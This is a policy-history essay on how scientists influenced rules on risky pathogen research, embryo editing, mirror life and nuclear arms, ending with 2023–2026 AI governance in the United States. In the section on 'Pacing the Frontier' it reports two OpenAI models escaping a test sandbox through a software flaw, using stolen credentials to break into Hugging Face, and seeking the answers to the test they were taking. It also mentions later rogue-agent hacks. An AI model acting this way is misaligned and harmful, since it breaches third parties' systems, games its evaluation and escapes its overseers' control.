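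In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause. They kept it up for about a year, while journals published both teams' papers. The researchers themselves decided when to stop and when to resume. Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the American government issued new rules for such research in February 2013, a month after the pause ended.

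Scientists lost that control in 2014. Federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax, smallpox and influenza samples, and the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and other scientists called for a halt to the riskiest experiments, while another group defended the work. That October the White House stopped new funding for gain-of-function studies of influenza and of the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS while advisers considered what to do. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department began sending the riskiest proposals to a review committee. The committee reviewed only a handful of projects over the next few years.

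The COVID-19 pandemic began in Wuhan, a Chinese city where scientists had manipulated bat coronaviruses, partly with American money. Researchers still disagree about whether the virus came from an animal or a laboratory, but suspicion of a laboratory origin made gain-of-function research a partisan issue in the United States.

In May 2024, the Biden White House issued a policy that required special review for more experiments. *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (University of Nebraska Medical Center, 2024) reports that the policy was narrower than an earlier proposal that had worried many scientists. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Lipsitch gave it an A minus but was disappointed at how little the public would learn about risky projects. Universities had a year to prepare. On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Donald Trump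 signed an order to replace it and suspend research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function work.

Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, but other experts thought it was so vague that it could stop useful, low-risk studies, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. The Chinese science journal *Keji Daobao* (2026) reported that officials suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so these experts had reason to worry.

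### The 2026 ban

The replacement came in July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline in Trump's order. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) forbids federal funding for work with a biological agent if the work could seriously harm society and is likely to produce any of seven outcomes. These include making the agent more harmful or easier to transmit, helping it resist treatment or vaccines, and recreating an extinct microbe. The NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls the policy the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research.

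Scientists had written most of the list. The seven outcomes nearly match those in a 2012 government policy, which drew on "experiments of concern" that a National Academies committee had identified in 2004. The committee had wanted experts to review these experiments before anyone did them, but in 2026 the government used the categories to decide what it would not fund.

The White House also gained more control over individual projects. A researcher whose proposal might fall under the ban must assess it with a university panel of at least five people who know the science. A single federal review body then advises the agency considering the grant. The agency must send the researchers' declarations to the White House budget office, and the budget and science offices can audit the agency's records. Agencies that want a faster review must consult the president's science and national security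 advisers. Scientists still assess the experiments but cannot change the categories.

The American Society for Microbiology said that the policy would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Lipsitch had asked for tighter control for more than a decade. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes him as saying that officials could apply the ban in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive".

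Trump would probably have acted even without Lipsitch and the other critics, because many of his supporters blamed the pandemic on a laboratory. But his officials would have had no ready definition of what to ban without the scientists' long argument. The split among experts also let politicians choose a side, much as Haas would expect.

A policy that rests on presidential authority is easy to replace. The rules changed in 2014, 2017, 2024, 2025 and 2026, each time without a vote in Congress. According to a footnote in the latest policy, the government would need new legislation to stop privately funded work. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to write their detailed guidance, and the 2025 suspensions continue at least until they do.

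### He Jiankui and Chinese law

Biologists had also tried to prevent the birth of genetically edited children. The CRISPR method, developed in 2012, made it much easier to change a chosen stretch of DNA. In March 2015 a group that included Berg and Baltimore called for a worldwide moratorium on changes to human DNA that descendants would inherit. That December the Chinese Academy of Sciences co-hosted an international summit in Washington. The summit's organisers said it would be irresponsible to use such editing in patients until it was safe and had broad public support.

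In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. Several American scientists had known about his plans or the pregnancy. Some had advised him not to go ahead, but none had made what they knew public.

The website of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, published an article praising the births as a historic breakthrough, then deleted it. Within a day of the news, 122 Chinese scientists published a joint statement on the social network Weibo. They called the experiment "crazy", said it had badly damaged the reputation of Chinese science and asked the authorities to investigate and legislate quickly. The national health authorities ordered an investigation the same day.

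Government rules from 2003 already forbade the use of genetically altered embryos to start a pregnancy, but carried no criminal penalty. Investigators reported in January 2019 that He Jiankui had forged ethical approval and avoided supervision in pursuit of fame. In December a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally. Two of his colleagues received lighter sentences. From 1 March 2021 a new provision of the criminal law made it a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo, punishable by up to seven years in prison in the most serious cases.

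The timing suggests that the scandal did more than the scientists to produce the new law. Experts in China and elsewhere had been warning about edited babies since at least 2015, but the government did not criminalize the practice until a little over two years after the births embarrassed China internationally. The leadership also had its own interests. The same amendments made it a crime to take Chinese genetic material out of the country in ways that endangered public health or the public interest, which the 122 scientists had not asked for.

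The scientists still made a difference to how the government saw the births. The *People's Daily* article shows that at least one official outlet was ready to treat the births as a national achievement. Once leading Chinese researchers had called the experiment a disgrace, the government could not easily do the same, and it could punish He Jiankui without appearing to give in to foreigners. Condemnation from abroad arrived at the same time, so nobody can say how much the Weibo statement added. The experts' influence is clearer in the law, which punishes people who implant edited embryos but does not ban editing them in a laboratory. The organisers of the 2015 summit had made roughly the same distinction.

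### Mirror life

Many of life's molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and their DNA from right-handed sugars. Chemists can make the opposite forms in small quantities. Some biologists hoped to eventually build an entire bacterium from them, to learn how life works and to manufacture drugs that the body would break down slowly.

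In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should build a mirror bacterium. Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, and several of her co-authors had themselves worked towards making mirror cells. They explained that immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, and so might fail to detect or destroy a mirror bacterium. Viruses and other natural enemies of bacteria probably could not attack it either. If it found enough food that has no left- or right-handed form, it could spread through soil, water, plants and animals, and nobody would have a way to remove it.

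"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" estimated that mirror bacteria were at least a decade away. It recommended that funders refuse to support attempts to create them unless new evidence showed that they would be safe, but it did not seek to stop research on mirror-image drugs. Unlike the Asilomar organisers, the scientists involved brought in immunologists, ecologists and security specialists from the start, and they published a technical report of about 300 pages so that others could check their reasoning.

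Giving up mirror bacteria requires very little sacrifice at present, because none exist and no army is known to want them. A weapon that could kill its owner's own crops and soldiers would also be a poor choice for a rational government. Scientists find it harder to agree on how early to stop. Some who accept a ban on mirror bacteria do not accept one on mirror ribosomes, which would be working mirror-image copies of the machinery that cells use to make proteins. A mirror ribosome could produce useful drugs much more cheaply, but it would also remove one of the largest obstacles to making a mirror cell.

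Some public bodies responded quickly. In 2025 UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The American policy of July 2026 includes "creation of mirror organisms" in a footnote to its list of banned outcomes, which bars federal agencies from funding it. Officials are unlikely to have thought of this without the warning in *Science*, because two years earlier almost no one outside a few laboratories knew of the danger. But the scientists were also fortunate that the White House was already writing a ban on risky biology for other reasons and could add mirror organisms in one line.

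*Keji Daobao* reported in September 2026 that no government had yet passed a law against mirror life and that scientists disagreed about whether to ban the research at this stage. The American restriction applies to federal funding. Universities that depend on federal grants must report privately funded work of this kind and could lose future grants by allowing it. A privately funded laboratory with no federal grants could still legally try to build a mirror bacterium in the United States.

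## Which conditions separate the successes from the failures

The table compares seventeen decisions on the conditions that participants and historians mention most often when explaining why experts prevailed or lost. Some entries are debatable, particularly those on how much a government thought it would lose by holding back.

| Decision | Agreement among experts | Access | Political centralization | Secrecy | Rivalry with another state | Substitute or low military value | Verification | Outcome |
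|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bombing of Japan, 1945 | Divided | Panel of four; petition blocked | High | High | At war | No | Not relevant | Bomb used |
| International control of atomic energy, 1946 | Broad in US | Good in Washington, none in Moscow | Mixed | Partial | Strong | No | International ownership | No agreement |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1950 | Advisers united, other physicists opposed them | Formal | High | High | Strong | Disputed | Tests probably detectable | Bomb built |
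| Soviet nuclear tests, 1958 and 1961 | Few objected | Direct | High | High | Strong | No | Not the obstacle | Tests held |
| Complete test ban, 1958–63 | Divided | Good | Mixed | Partial | Strong | No | Disputed underground | No agreement |
| Partial test ban, 1963 | Divided | Good | Mixed | Partial | Strong | Underground tests still legal | Each side's own instruments | Treaty |
| Multiple warheads, 1969–72 | Many opposed them | Good | Mixed | Partial | Strong | No | Satellites could not count them | No limit |
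| Missile defence, 1972 | Majority, with strong dissent | Good, also through Congress | Mixed | Partial | Strong | Decoys could defeat it | Satellites | Treaty until 2002 |
| US germ weapons, 1969 | Broad | Good | Mixed | Partial | Strong | Low value | None | Renounced |
| Soviet germ weapons, 1971 | Unknown | Direct | High | High | Strong | Value in doubt | None | Programme expanded |
| Soviet response to SDI, 1985–87 | Broad | Direct | High | Partial | Strong | Cheaper countermeasures | Not needed | No matching system |
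| Soviet test moratorium, 1985–87 | Broad among advisers | Direct | High | Falling | Strong | Temporary loss only | Seismic stations | Pause, then tests |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Broad after debate | Direct to funder | Low | Low | Little | Most research continued | Funding and publication | Pause, then guidelines |
| CFCs, 1987 | Broad on the forecast | Allies in government | Low | Low | Commercial | Substitutes in sight | Reports and air samples | Cuts, then phase-out |
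| Gain-of-function research, 2014–26 | Divided | Varied | High (White House) | Low | Little | No military demand | Funding audits | Pauses, then funding ban |
| Embryo editing in China, 2018–21 | Broad | Public statement | High | Low | Little | No military demand | Investigation | New crime |
| Mirror bacteria, 2024–26 | Broad | Published warning | High (White House) | Low | Little | No present use | Grant conditions | US funding ban |

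### Agreement and access

All eight advisers who met in October 1949 opposed an all-out hydrogen bomb programme, but Truman ordered one anyway, so their agreement was not sufficient. Disagreement in the wider profession may explain this failure, since Teller and Lawrence were lobbying for the bomb, but experts have also won while divided. The 1963 test ban went ahead despite Teller's opposition, as did the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty despite Albert Wohlstetter's support for the Safeguard missile defence system.

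*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) gives more weight to agreement among experts. It contrasts the missile defence experts and the Asilomar biologists with researchers in nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. In 2003 Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley, two leading figures in the field, argued publicly over what molecular machines could ever do. Stix and Maas think the divided community missed a chance to interest politicians in responsible development. Perhaps it did, but there is little reason to assume politicians would have acted on a united appeal about a danger nobody had yet seen.

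Their practical advice is more persuasive. They borrow a concept from constitutional law, the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same policy for different reasons and leave the deeper dispute unsettled. This might have helped the 1949 advisers, because a joint proposal to ban hydrogen bomb tests would have let both factions keep their own views of the weapon.

In every success, the experts had some way to reach the people in charge, even if only through a published warning that officials read. Experts also had access in several failures, including Kurchatov's appeal to Khrushchev in 1958, and Ovchinnikov used his access to expand a germ weapons programme.

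A rule can give experts more dependable access than a friendship can. After a murder trial in 1922, an American federal court refused to admit scientific evidence unless scientists generally accepted the method behind it. This helped keep the polygraph, or lie detector, out of courtrooms, as Issues in Science and Technology recounts. Employers had no such rule, and in 1983 a congressional research office estimated that Americans outside the federal government were taking more than a million polygraph tests a year, even though it found little evidence that the tests worked.

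### Rivalry, military value and verification

All five decisions that involved no military rival ended in at least some restraint, compared with five of the twelve that involved one. Rivalry made restraint harder because each government had to consider what would happen if it stopped and the other side did not.

The most common condition among the successes was that the government could give up the technology without losing much. After 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union could keep testing nuclear weapons underground. Nixon had nuclear weapons and did not need germ weapons, Gorbachev could answer SDI with countermeasures, and makers of spray cans had other propellants. But low value was not enough to ensure restraint, because the Soviet government expanded its germ weapons programme even though its officers doubted the weapons were useful.

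It is circular to explain leaders' agreement to stop by saying they expected to lose little, if the only evidence for that expectation is that they agreed. The evidence has to come from before the decision, such as the Air Force's apparent lack of interest in buying the tularemia weapon. Experts are more likely to succeed when leaders place a low value on a weapon, but that low value is also partly the result of the experts' own arguments. Garwin and Bethe argued that decoys would defeat missile defences, and Oppenheimer's committee argued that existing atomic bombs could answer a Soviet hydrogen bomb. Officials were more receptive to the first argument.

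Lamberth and Scharre say the desirability of arms control depends on how a weapon's perceived military value compares with its perceived horror, which includes the danger that it will destabilise international politics. Their main example is that governments have banned chemical weapons and kept nuclear ones, which are far more destructive but also more useful to them. The hydrogen bomb debate shows why horror alone may not help the experts. Fermi and Rabi thought the weapon's destructive power made it evil, while Senator McMahon thought it made the weapon decisive in war.

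Verification mattered most when a government feared that a rival's cheating would hurt it. The complete and partial test bans involved the same governments and scientists in the same years, but only the partial ban could work without inspectors. Missile defences and multiple warheads offer a similar comparison. Nixon's renunciation of germ weapons needed no verification, but it did not restrain Moscow.

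### Whether centralization blocks experts

Velikhov's influence on Gorbachev shows that political centralization does not always block experts, but one case with a favourable leader is too little evidence to estimate how often it does.

Where decisions were centralized, some leaders chose restraint and others did not. Khrushchev tested bombs over his physicists' objections and Brezhnev's government expanded its germ weapons, but Gorbachev stopped nuclear testing for 18 months. This fits the view that experts' influence changes with the leader. It can also change in a democracy when a president can act alone, as the repeated changes to American rules on gain-of-function research show.

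Cross discusses a study of European acid rain policy by the political scientist Anthony Zito, who found that dispersed power gave experts many places to make their case but also gave their opponents many places to defeat it. Zito concluded that experts do best early, before anyone knows what a change will cost. The pause in recombinant DNA research fits this conclusion. The hydrogen bomb is a counterexample, because the advisers spoke up before anyone knew how to build it and still failed to stop it.

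Secrecy did more consistent harm. All four decisions with high secrecy went against restraint, although all four also involved a war or a strong rival. Secrecy kept outsiders from developing the Fermi-Rabi proposal in Washington and from questioning Ovchinnikov's claims in Moscow. Scientists' own secrecy can also do harm. In 1939 Szilard urged physicists to withhold their findings on nuclear fission, and some journals cooperated. According to Issues in Science and Technology, Igor Kurchatov and his Soviet colleagues noticed fewer papers appearing, took this as confirmation that a bomb was possible, and pressed their government harder to take it seriously.

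### Weaknesses of the comparison

The table has only 17 decisions, but seven conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 128 ways, so several explanations will fit the decisions equally well. The decisions are also not independent, since Bethe worked on both the test ban and missile defence, and governments learned from earlier negotiations. Comparing close pairs, such as the two test bans, gives better evidence than counting all the rows because more of the circumstances stay the same.

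When experts fail to influence policy, the reason may have less to do with how well they communicate than with whether politicians want their advice. Löblová (2018) suggests this in *Epistemic communities and experts in health policy-making*, which examines experts who wanted European governments to assess the benefits and costs of medical treatments before paying for them. In Poland, these experts trained officials, gained influence in the health ministry and persuaded the minister that their method would solve urgent problems, including compliance with a European directive. Czech experts pursued the same goal and failed. Löblová's explanation is also plausible for weapons, since Melvin Laird wanted a review of germ warfare because he expected criticism, and Gorbachev needed a cheap answer to SDI.

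Historians also tend to choose famous cases. Scientists who never got a hearing may have left few records, and so may an official who quietly dropped a dangerous proposal after talking to an adviser. Cross, who had studied nine European epistemic communities, later turned to "non-cases" as well. This helps reduce the bias towards successes, but a researcher still has to decide which of the countless groups without influence might have had some.

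Much of the evidence for private persuasion comes from the recollections of the people who did the persuading, such as Meselson on the toxin decision and Velikhov on the seismic stations. Historians can compare Velikhov's account with an official document, but they do not always have one for such recollections.

All these problems apply to the counterfactual test. The judgement that Nixon would probably have renounced germ weapons without Meselson rests on what other officials wanted, and nobody can test it. Haas was also cautious, concluding that expert networks affect the form of policy choices but that the distribution of power between states still strongly limits how far governments follow experts' advice.

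### Critics and revisions of the theory

One of the earliest criticisms appeared in the same 1992 journal issue as Haas's theory. Sebenius (1992), in *Challenging conventional explanations of international cooperation*, described epistemic communities as coalitions of "believers" who try to grow until they can get their policy adopted. He argued that they do this through bargaining, which the theory had almost no account of. He also objected to treating cooperation as something that either happens or does not, since two governments may reach an agreement that leaves both worse off than a different agreement would have.

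The test ban negotiations support his argument. Experts can change what each government believes it would gain from a deal, which can widen the range of terms both would accept. Seismologists did this when they showed how much their instruments could detect. But no scientific finding could make either side compromise on the number of inspections. The partial treaty of 1963 also fits his objection to treating cooperation as all or nothing.

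According to Cross, other critics thought Haas had made influence look too easy. David Toke and Ronald Krebs argued that researchers assumed experts had little trouble reaching decision-makers. Krebs added that experts may be pursuing their careers or their own country's interests, and that leaders consult them on technical details but rarely on basic questions of foreign policy. Claire Dunlop complained that the theory did not say which of the experts' shared beliefs mattered most.

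Cross replied that many epistemic communities already have members inside government, and that diplomats, military officers and judges can form them as well as scientists. She also disputed the idea that experts gain influence mainly after a crisis. Leaders may consult them more often then, but do not necessarily follow their advice. Her main proposal was that a community's strength depends on its cohesion. Cohesion depends on how members are selected and trained, the frequency and quality of their meetings, and whether they share professional norms and a common culture.

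The reply about access works well for ozone, where officials who accepted the scientists' case negotiated the treaty, but less well for Eisenhower's science advisers, whose committee sat in the White House until Nixon abolished it. Cohesion also doesn't easily explain why Oppenheimer's committee lost in 1949. Cross allows for this by saying the political context determines how high a barrier the experts face. This is sensible but makes her hypothesis hard to test unless researchers measure the barrier before they know the result.

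Later work moves further from the idea that experts are a distinct group advising a government. Emanuel Adler, who helped develop the theory, calls it incomplete because it neglected what experts and officials do in practice (Faculti, *Epistemic Communities of Practice*, 2023). Demortain (2017) argues that expertise is spread among international bureaucracies and other participants, so no single community holds it. The ozone panels, which included industry engineers and government scientists, fit this description better than Szilard's petition.

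### Which lessons apply to AI

In 2019 Maas drew three lessons from nuclear arms control for military AI. The first two are that international norms can slow the spread of a weapon and that organised communities of experts can help bring about arms control. The third is that many military AI systems will remain prone to "normal accidents", failures to be expected in complex systems, so a promise of human control will often be inadequate. The record since 1945 only partly supports the lesson about experts.

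In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) applied Cross's work to campaigns by AI researchers between 2013 and 2019. They had access to politicians and executives, shared a professional culture, and intervened while the terms of debate were still open. They had helped put autonomous weapons on the international agenda but had not obtained a ban. Belfield also treated them as workers with bargaining power, because companies could not easily replace them. Specialists with little industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. In 2018, after about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against a Pentagon AI project, the company said it would not renew the contract.

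Few nuclear scientists had this kind of power, because one government ran the programme and could keep objectors away from it. In American military AI, according to Belfield, the government, company managers and employees could each block a change. But a refusal at one company restrains the state only if other companies cannot do the work. Belfield also warned that a larger supply of trained researchers might weaken their bargaining power and their common culture. Software that did more of their work would weaken their bargaining power too.

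Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and argued that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. It supplies concepts such as deterrence, makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, and helps people avoid policies that failed. Toby Ord, for example, used Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project to argue that secrecy would not give a leading AI developer much extra time to make its system safe. As Ord and other scholars in the review recognise, these are better reasons to study the history than to expect the same results with AI. There was only one early nuclear age, and we cannot observe how it would have gone under different conditions.

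*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) calls for AI researchers to take a leading role in arms control research. Drawing on an article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, it points out that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, while private companies lead in AI. Experts therefore have to persuade companies as well as governments. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) argues that the leading laboratories can now alter global security faster than states can write rules. The closest historical case may be DuPont, whose cooperation made it easier to eliminate CFCs. But DuPont could expect to profit from substitutes, whereas an AI company has no obvious substitute to sell if a government limits its most capable models.

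The general usefulness of AI makes that difficulty worse. Lamberth and Scharre compare it to electricity and the internal combustion engine. A government that gave up germ weapons lost one weapon of doubtful value, but one that gave up advanced AI would lose uses in medicine, industry and war. AI as a whole therefore lacks the condition that came closest to being present in every success, though particular uses may still meet it. Most of the arms control proposals that Hatz reviewed focus on specific, well-defined military capabilities. Governments took roughly the same approach in 1963, when they banned some nuclear tests and allowed the rest.

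AI also changes quickly. Governments took almost five years to negotiate the test ban, and nuclear weapons did not change enough in that time to make the talks pointless. An agreement that describes today's AI models could be out of date before governments ratify it. A partial solution is to let members tighten existing limits without a new treaty, as the Montreal Protocol does, but its members usually wait for a scientific assessment that takes years.

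Verification is the most serious difference. Inspectors under the 1987 missile treaty measured neutrons from the warheads to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz explain that no comparable instrument can show whether an AI model will behave dangerously. Researchers can examine a model's internal workings, but not yet well enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept. Fujimoto and Benz see a closer parallel in the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal verification system because research is spread among many public and private laboratories and has many civilian uses.

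Some researchers would count chips instead. Advanced AI requires large numbers of specialised chips, and few companies can make them, so governments might control chips somewhat as they control uranium. One study in Hatz's review argues that this could make verification about as manageable as it was for nuclear weapons. Another points out that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and that anyone can copy a model once its developer releases it. Fujimoto and Benz suggest limiting computing power only for military systems, to avoid holding back civilian research. But inspectors would then have to distinguish military from civilian computing, and the same chips can do both.

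Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge that some critics think arms control exposes a country's weaknesses, or may make war more likely by upsetting the balance of power. They also concede that it may be too early for formal limits on AI, because governments are still deciding how they want to use it. For now they favour confidence-building measures, such as telling rivals about military AI research. Governments would give up much less under these measures than under a treaty, but a rival would still have to decide whether to believe what it was told.

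## AI researchers and the United States government

In the summer of 2026, more than a thousand employees of the leading American AI companies, including several company leaders, asked the government to help find ways to slow their own work. President Trump's officials held back some of the companies' models that year, but mostly for reasons and by methods the researchers had not proposed. Researchers had more success with his predecessor, but what they obtained lasted less than fifteen months.

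### The 2023 letters and Biden's order

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, signed it, but no leading company paused. In May researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had not signed the March letter.

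On 30 October, President Joe Biden signed an order on AI safety, *Executive Order 14110* (2023). It required companies training models larger than any then in use to notify the government and share the results of their safety tests. Biden's officials might well have acted without the letters, because ChatGPT's popularity had already made AI a political issue. The researchers' influence is easier to see in the order's attention to future models, which few politicians had discussed before that year.

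The order rested on presidential authority, and Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Within days he ordered a plan to keep the United States ahead in AI, as Edwards (2025) reported in *Trump’s Executive Order Calls for AI Action Plan*. Officials also shifted their attention from AI safety, such as whether a model shares human values, to security, such as protecting systems from cyberattacks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Researchers who feared losing control of AI had less to offer a government worried mainly about hackers and China.

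### The testing framework of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company gave it only to selected organisations. The White House then prepared an order on testing new models before release. Trump dropped the order on 21 May, as Binkley and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump says he’s calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, attributed his decision to lobbying by technology billionaires, although many of Trump's supporters wanted regulation.

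Twelve days later Trump signed a similar order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It allowed the government up to 30 days with a new model, down from 90 in a leaked draft. Agencies were to develop classified tests of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to be "covered". A developer could then let the government examine a covered model before sharing it with other trusted partners, and could help choose partners who would use it to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. Participation was voluntary, and Trump wrote into the order that it did not authorise a licensing requirement.

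The order gave no role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that had tested models for safety since Biden's presidency. CAISI had just announced new testing agreements with companies, but a person familiar with the matter told Axios that it had been told to take the announcement down while the White House worked on the order. The Treasury would lead a new clearing house for software flaws, although CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* noted that much of the government's expertise in such flaws lay in agencies that the Treasury only had to consult. The government still drew on technical experts, including the NSA's, but it chose specialists in cyber defence over the people who had been studying AI models for signs of other dangers.

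Officials finished the framework in early August and did not publish it. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare article, that in October it was still unclear which models the framework covered or who had seen it. Few employees of AI companies have security clearances, so most of the people who understand the models could not check whether the classified tests measured the right things. Tech Policy Press raised a related problem about choosing a threshold. The computing power used to train a model is easy to measure, but further training can make the finished model more dangerous while using very little computing power.

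### The recall of Anthropic's models

On 10 June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in which he worried that AI was advancing much faster than political institutions could respond. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wanted mandatory tests for several dangers, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and a legal power for the government to block dangerous models. On 12 June, the government blocked two of Anthropic's models.

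The Commerce Department used export controls to stop foreigners from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic complied by suspending both models entirely. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported that the apparent cause was a warning from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. It called the decision arbitrary because the government had applied no formal test or agreed threshold. In *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Hendrix (2026) saw the episode as more evidence that the country needed a stable system of regulation.

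The legal basis was also weak. Export rules can treat the release of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but they are hard to apply to answers that a model has not yet produced, as an essay on the Harvard Law Review website explained. Officials might have listed the models themselves as controlled goods, but in May 2025 Trump's Commerce Department had rescinded the Biden-era rule that would have created the necessary category.

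Anthropic restored access on 1 July. By then OpenAI had limited the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argued that a voluntary framework means little when companies have seen what happens to a rival that displeases the government. The think tank is critical of Trump, and Conner wrote both this article and the one in Lawfare, but he noted that experts of different political views had reached the same conclusion. David Sacks, an investor who had been Trump's chief adviser on AI, also attacked the restrictions. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) quoted his warning that the country would depart from its pro-innovation strategy "at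 our peril".

Technical experts did much to alert officials to the danger but apparently had very little say in the response. Anthropic's announcement in April gave the White House more reason to prepare an order that spring, and Amazon's warning seems to have prompted the recall. Neither company needed to persuade officials to care about cyberattacks. Once warned, officials chose a remedy that no researcher is known to have recommended. It is hard to tell how much safety motivated them, because the administration was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic.

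These measures delayed the release of models but did not slow their development, which was the subject of the researchers' main request in 2026. The measures were fairly easy to accept for a government determined to stay ahead of China, because American companies could keep training more powerful models while officials examined the previous ones.

### Pacing the Frontier

In July two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, broke out of a closed test environment. They used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, contained it and reported it to the police days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own tests (Nolan, 2026, *More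 than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He said it had led OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI also shut down the prototype. The government's new framework would probably not have caught the problem, because it gives officials access to models that a company is about to share with others, and OpenAI had never meant to release this one.

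On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the United States government to back international work on "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In practice, such tools would have to include verification.

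The published statement carries 1,171 signatures, and press counts that week ranged from 1,134 to 1,224. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, OpenAI's chief research officer and the head of AI safety at Google. Scientists of this rank had made appeals about AI before, but seldom with so many of their own staff. Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, disagreed with it, according to Semafor's *AI leaders back calls for US to pace tech development* (2026), although his chief scientist had signed.

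Signing did not commit anyone to slowing down now. Peter Wildeford, who leads policy work at the AI Policy Network, told Fortune that the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause. Others wanted more than the statement requested. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the situation to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that survival required slowing the race. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government became involved. The wording let all of them sign without agreeing on whether or when to slow down, much like the incompletely theorized agreements that Stix and Maas recommend. It also left the government free to welcome the general idea and do very little.

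The administration did not take up the request that summer. Gioino (2026) reported in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* that a week after the request, the administration met AI companies to discuss its own finished framework, while Senate Democrats complained of "unpredictable" governance. Under the June order, that framework lets officials inspect individual models, but it gives them no way to slow several companies at once or to check what a foreign laboratory is doing.

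Some officials were more receptive than this response suggests. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that they privately considered a fully hands-off approach untenable. Fear of cyberattacks had already led them to intervene twice that summer. But a government can protect banks from a new hacking tool without foreign agreement, whereas the signatories wanted it to prepare for restraint that would work only if China took part.

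### Amodei's proposal and the antitrust suit

Anthropic wrote in June that the world would benefit from the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself* said that this would need cooperation from rival companies and governments, and that some critics did not believe AI was about to improve itself. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reported that by early September Anthropic had paused some of its training after more incidents of AI agents hacking other systems. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that many executives and researchers no longer thought they could safely slow the race on their own.

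On 12 September Amodei called on AI companies to slow development of powerful systems, as Daily Sabah reported in *AI leaders call to slow development amid fears for humanity's future* (2026). An agreement among competitors to hold back a product can break American competition law, so he also asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss safety. Altman replied that safety work did not have to wait for a waiver, and Trump rejected a slowdown.

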